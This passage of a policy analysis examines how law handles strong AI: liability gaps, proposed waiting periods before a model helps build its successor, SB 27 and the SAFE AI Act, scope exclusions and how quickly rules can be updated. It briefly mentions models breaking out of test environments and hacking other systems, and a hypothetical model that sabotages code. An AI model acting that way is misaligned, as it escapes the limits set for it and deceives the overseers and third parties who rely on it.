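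Negligence law also gives a developer too little reason to prevent a loss larger than the company is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and removes a one-in-1,000 chance that a laboratory's agent will cause $1 trillion in damage. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society (a thousandth of $1 trillion). But a laboratory worth $50 billion cannot pay more than that in compensation, so the safeguard saves it only $50 million in expected liability, half its cost.

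Product-liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. In the United States this normally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, so it would cover the successor at most. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Putting into service includes a first commercial use in the EU, so the Dublin office's use of the agent might be enough. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a patient whose treatment went wrong might have a case, while the hospital or a company like Hugging Face would not.

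All three kinds of law apply mainly when someone has suffered harm or an intrusion. If the laboratory uses its model to build a more capable one, and nothing escapes, it has not broken into a computer, injured anyone or sold a defective product. General law covers many accidents at an exempt laboratory, but it hardly regulates how fast the laboratory improves its models or who checks them during that process.

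### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

Several recent proposals would regulate AI-assisted AI development as an activity. Lawmakers who did this would not have to decide whether a system is conscious, as intelligent as a person or superintelligent. They would also avoid the central difficulty of banning recursive self-improvement, which is defining the term.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law with five elements, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". After training a new frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for in-house AI research. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, explains that the wait would apply only to significantly more capable models. Developers would also have to assess risks whenever they began to train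 a frontier model or use one internally. If the imaginary laboratory finished its model on 1 March, its engineers could not use it to build the successor until 30 April at the earliest.

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay during which it will not apply the new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (Amodei's essay, quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The delay could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Separately, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

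Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that it would take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would then add 84 days if research stopped completely during each one, but it would not, because engineers could keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

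The exact number of days is unreliable because those figures depend on one forecast of how AI speeds up research. The argument for a short delay is still convincing, since the older model is only slightly worse. A waiting period may be more useful for inspection than for delay. If an evaluator discovers on the twentieth day that a model sabotages code, the model has not yet written any of its successor's training code. This only helps if somebody inspects the model during that time, so it makes sense that Amodei also proposes testing and evaluators inside companies.

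The rule would still need definitions. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a fault in a data centre might be doing maintenance, but the repair would also speed up the next training run. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its usefulness. The law would also have to define when training ends, because a developer that kept adjusting a model could claim either that the waiting period had not begun or that it was long over.

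A California bill deals with that last problem through a waiting period. SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would count the period from the last change to a model's weights, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Until the period ended, the developer could train and evaluate the model, provide it to customers and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. A model that constantly rewrote its own weights would never complete the period, so the bill would bar its use for that research without having to define self-modification.

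SB 27 would also limit the share of a developer's computing power that could go to frontier AI research, including the agents that carry it out. The limit would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. This is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating companies, and it would also not cover smaller developers. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

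### Limits on the growth of capabilities

A waiting period controls when a developer may use a model but not how much better the next one can be. The federal SAFE AI Act would address both. Three members of Congress, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

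According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require developers to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

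Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce, because a developer already records how many chips it uses and for how long. Like compute thresholds, they would become looser in practice as training methods improved. Limits on capabilities would avoid this problem but would need a reliable scale. If CAISI allowed scores on a set of research tasks to rise by 10% every three months, a developer could hold back on those tasks while improving at others, and a model that already scored 98% would have little room to show further progress. CAISI would need to keep replacing its tests, and its evaluators would need to see results during training, before a model exceeded the limit.

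The draft would make that possible by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The imaginary laboratory could no longer avoid scrutiny by keeping its model in-house, and no court would have to decide whether its own engineers counted as a market. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a hospital would not have to prove that anyone had been careless or had meant to break in.

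The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of the bill's other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the laboratory could keep using its in-house model without most of the new duties until July 2028, and by then it would already have sold the successor.

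## Do exclusions shape priorities, and can the law be updated in time?

A gap in the law does less damage if officials notice it early and start fixing it. One complaint about exclusions is that they make this less likely, because a government that calls strong AI theoretical signals to agencies, funders and companies that the subject can wait.

Excluding strong AI from a law might shape priorities even if nobody involved thinks it is impossible or harmless. Suppose an agency has two analysts who work on AI, and the instructions for its annual plan exclude strong AI. The analysts spend no time on the subject, so the agency asks for no money for it the following year. A university that depends on the agency's grants then proposes a project on something else. Companies hire compliance staff to meet legal duties, so they don't have that reason to hire anyone for a system the law exempts.

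### Looking for the effect

If the exclusion shaped priorities, there should be evidence of it. An agency might cite the exclusion in a plan, a funder might reject a proposal as out of scope, or a member of Congress might quote the exclusion against a bill. Without such documents, a researcher could compare the staff and budgets of agencies that received the exclusion with those of similar agencies that did not. Agencies had already mostly ignored strong AI in 2019, so showing that they ignored it in 2021 would not be enough.

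There seems to be no evidence of this kind for Vought's exclusion, which was in a draft for ten months and then disappeared. The closest evidence is Feldman's letter at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which suggests that officials will use a White House draft immediately if it supports an argument they want to make. But Feldman cited the draft's warning against precaution, not the exclusion.

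Vought's draft also excluded the government's own use of AI, but officials worked on that subject anyway. Trump issued an executive order on it in December 2020, and OMB devoted a memorandum to it in 2024. So a subject that one document excludes can still get its own document. But government use had advantages that strong AI lacked, since agencies were already running AI programs and groups such as EPIC were asking OMB to address them.

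### How many agencies wrote the plans

Agencies' response to the final memorandum suggests that the exclusion, if it had stayed in, could have altered the plans of only about one agency in eight. Agencies had until May 2021 to submit the plans that Vought required, but by late 2022 about 88% of those that probably had to submit one had not done so.

Agencies did little better with their other AI duties. Of the 45 requirements in a 2020 statute and two executive orders, fewer than 40% could be confirmed from public records as carried out. About half or more of the agencies had not published the required lists of their AI uses. Some may have done work that they never made public. After the change of president in January 2021, agencies probably also felt less urgency to write a plan for the previous administration's memorandum.

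These figures make it hard to believe that one sentence about scope would have redirected the government's work. However, agencies may respond differently to an exclusion than to a duty, because writing a plan takes staff and time, while following an exclusion takes neither. Low compliance is therefore good evidence that the exclusion would have changed few plans, but weaker evidence that officials would have ignored it. The plans also suggest a simpler reason for neglect, which is that most agencies were doing little planning about AI regulation of any kind.

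Compliance was better in 2024, when OMB required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish plans for following its new memorandum. Only about half met the September deadline, according to Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that the largest agencies did better, with 19 of 24 publishing on time and the rest within several weeks. It also found that 45 of 80 chief AI officers had documented experience in technology outside government, but only a minority of those 45 seemed to have worked mainly on AI. Appointing an official and setting a deadline apparently gets agencies to write plans, but officials without a background in AI may not think to include systems nobody has asked about.

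### A defence committee on future AI

Congress has since ordered one department, the Department of Defense, to consider strong AI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the department. Lawmakers put a version of the bill into the annual defence authorisation act and gave the committee a less specific name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes its members as "top brass".

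The provision is section 1535 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The department had to form the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee's job includes forecasting how AI will develop, studying what adversaries are building, and writing policies for adopting advanced systems and reducing their risks. The advanced systems include those "approaching artificial general intelligence", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*.

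The act does not define artificial general intelligence, as Lawfare points out. The omission does little harm in a study mandate, because the committee can choose a working definition and nobody faces a penalty for reading the term differently.

Section 1535 came almost six years after Vought's draft and eight years after the 2017 Senate bill, which would have set up a committee on both narrow and general AI. So treating strong AI as theoretical did not permanently stop lawmakers from addressing it, though it may have delayed the work. But the Section 1535 committee advises the armed forces, while Vought was writing to agencies that regulate civilian products.

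Civilian policy has also changed. On 2 June 2026 Trump told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to advanced models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls this the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI.

The most likely reason for these changes is that AI systems visibly improved. The White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Over the next year, direct orders and public concern about new AI products probably influenced agencies more than the Blueprint did. Foley & Lardner's *What the New Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity Means* (2026) explains that executive orders are not legislation but do shape agencies' priorities, particularly in procurement, enforcement and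 coordination. This gives some support to the complaint about exclusions because it suggests that agencies respond to signals from the White House, though a signal backed by government contracts is much stronger than a sentence about what a memorandum excludes.

### A new label with the same legal scope

Trump's September order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), changed the government's name for AI but kept the legal definition, so it is close to an experiment on whether labels matter.

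According to the law firm Wiley's client alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), agencies must use the new term in new letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants don't change unless they are amended. Wiley warns that federal language may now diverge from that of state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

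Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes the practical problem as managing two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not others. Suppose a hospital accepts a federal grant with conditions on its use of "Super Intelligence". A lawyer who gives the term its usual meaning will conclude that the conditions concern machines that do not exist yet. If the agency is using the order's definition, the conditions also cover the program that predicts which patients will miss appointments.

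Agencies adopted the label quickly. On 2 October, the government's website AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used the new term, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a tracking page. By 29 October, the site had a new title and no longer used "AI". Other pages mix the two terms. Giella found a State Department page that calls a programme the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then refers to "AI" four times.

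Nobody has shown that an agency moved staff or money because of the new name. Two months is a short time, and Trump also set up a task force on the subject, so the effect of the name would be hard to isolate. But the contrast with the missing plans of 2021 helps show why a quick change of vocabulary is poor evidence of a change in priorities, since officials can replace a word on a website in an afternoon.

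The label may even make it harder to set priorities. A federal official who wants to warn about AI that exceeds people at most tasks would now confuse readers by calling it superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said Congress would use the new term only for a frontier language model close to "the high bar of super intelligence", as Giella reports.

The order could still affect the law through the new statutory definition that the president's science adviser had to propose by 28 November. Wiley expects the proposal to touch several statutes, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorise AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If Congress changed only the names, the law would work as before. If it limited the shared definition to systems beyond human ability, programmes that rely on the shared definition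 might lose their authority to fund ordinary machine learning. That change would do the opposite of Vought's exclusion and leave out narrow AI.

### How lawmakers can correct a scope clause

Defenders of an exclusion can accept that it leaves a gap but argue that lawmakers can close it when necessary. How long this takes depends on what has to change and who has to agree.

| Method | Who decides | What can change | Approximate time |
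|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order or OMB memorandum | President or OMB | Instructions to agencies | Days for an order; ten months for the 2020 memorandum |
| South Korean decree | President and cabinet | Compute threshold and related conditions | A few months |
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | Compute threshold, benchmarks, required documents | Three to six months, plus drafting |
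| California's yearly review of SB 53 | A state department recommends and the legislature decides | Definitions | About a year after the recommendation |
| New EU regulation | Parliament and the governments | Anything in the Act | Eight months for the 2026 Omnibus; more than three years for the Act itself |

South Korea's government can issue a decree without a vote in the National Assembly, but it normally has to publish the draft for at least 40 days of comment. In the EU, Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object after the Commission adopts a delegated act, and either can extend that by three more.

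Under California's review process, the state's technology department must send its first recommendations by January 2027 and new ones every year, but the legislature would have to pass a bill to change a definition. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a change recommended in January 2027 would usually begin in January 2028.

Delay makes a numerical threshold less accurate. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, a new threshold that was right when officials began the revision will be about 2.8 times too high if the revision takes 18 months, but only 19% too high if it takes three. Officials could allow for this by setting the new threshold lower than current models require, although it would then cover some harmless models for a while.

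The quicker ways of updating the law also change less of it. The Commission can lower a threshold by delegated act, but it cannot decide that in-house use counts as placing a model on the market, because that depends on the Act's articles. The South Korean government can fill in by decree only the details that the statute leaves to one. An American president can quickly rewrite instructions to agencies but cannot give them powers that Congress has withheld. The next president can revoke those instructions just as quickly.

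Revisions do not always close gaps, either. New York's 2026 amendments removed the rule on distilled models, and Colorado's replacement law is narrower than the original. Companies that would have to pay for new duties have a strong reason to lobby whenever lawmakers revise a law, while the people who would benefit may not know about the revision.

### Was there enough time after 2020?

Almost 35 months passed between Vought's draft and the release of ChatGPT, long enough to use any method in the table except an EU law as slow as the AI Act. OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, while OMB was still working on the final memorandum. A government that took this as a warning would have had 29 months to act before general-purpose AI reached the wider public.

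The EU's experience is less encouraging. EU negotiators removed Slovenia's exclusion before ChatGPT appeared, but the Commission could not enforce any duties on model companies until 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Much of that time went into working out what the duties should be. Removing an exclusion helps immediately only if the law already contains suitable duties, and the EU had none for general-purpose models.

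### Forecasts and the time left

Some forecasters expect the next large change in AI sooner than most of these methods could respond. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to hand society over to AI.

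If this is right, California's first review will come too late, because new definitions would take effect in January 2028. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also come too late because of its 18-month delay. A South Korean decree or an EU delegated act could be ready in time if officials started early in 2027, but they would have to start before the evidence was clear, which supporters of exclusions have generally advised governments not to do.

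Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a much better model still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and satisfy its insurers. If most organisations take years to do this, lawmakers will see problems at the first few before the rest follow, and a yearly review may be fast enough.

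This argument is convincing for AI that hospitals, banks and schools use. It is much weaker for a developer that uses its own model to build the next one, because the developer has no customers to persuade and its engineers already know how to use the model. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, though they do not assume it ends in superintelligence. Even on their view, lawmakers have more time to correct a rule about AI in hospitals than one about AI used in AI research.

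A drafter who does not know which forecast is right could put an end date on the exclusion. Congress already uses end dates for some AI programmes. Section 1533 of the same defence act sets up a team to assess the department's AI models and ends it by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). An exclusion that expired after two years would lapse and close the gap even if the legislature were too busy or divided to act, whereas a permanent one would remain. Anyone who wanted to keep the exclusion would have to explain why the systems it covers are still hypothetical.

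The drafter would also have to write the duties that apply once the exclusion ends. If Slovenia's exclusion had become law with a two-year limit and nothing else, model companies might have come under rules they could not follow. A short duty to report a model's capabilities and internal uses would be easier to write in advance, because the drafter would not need to know what the model will be used for.
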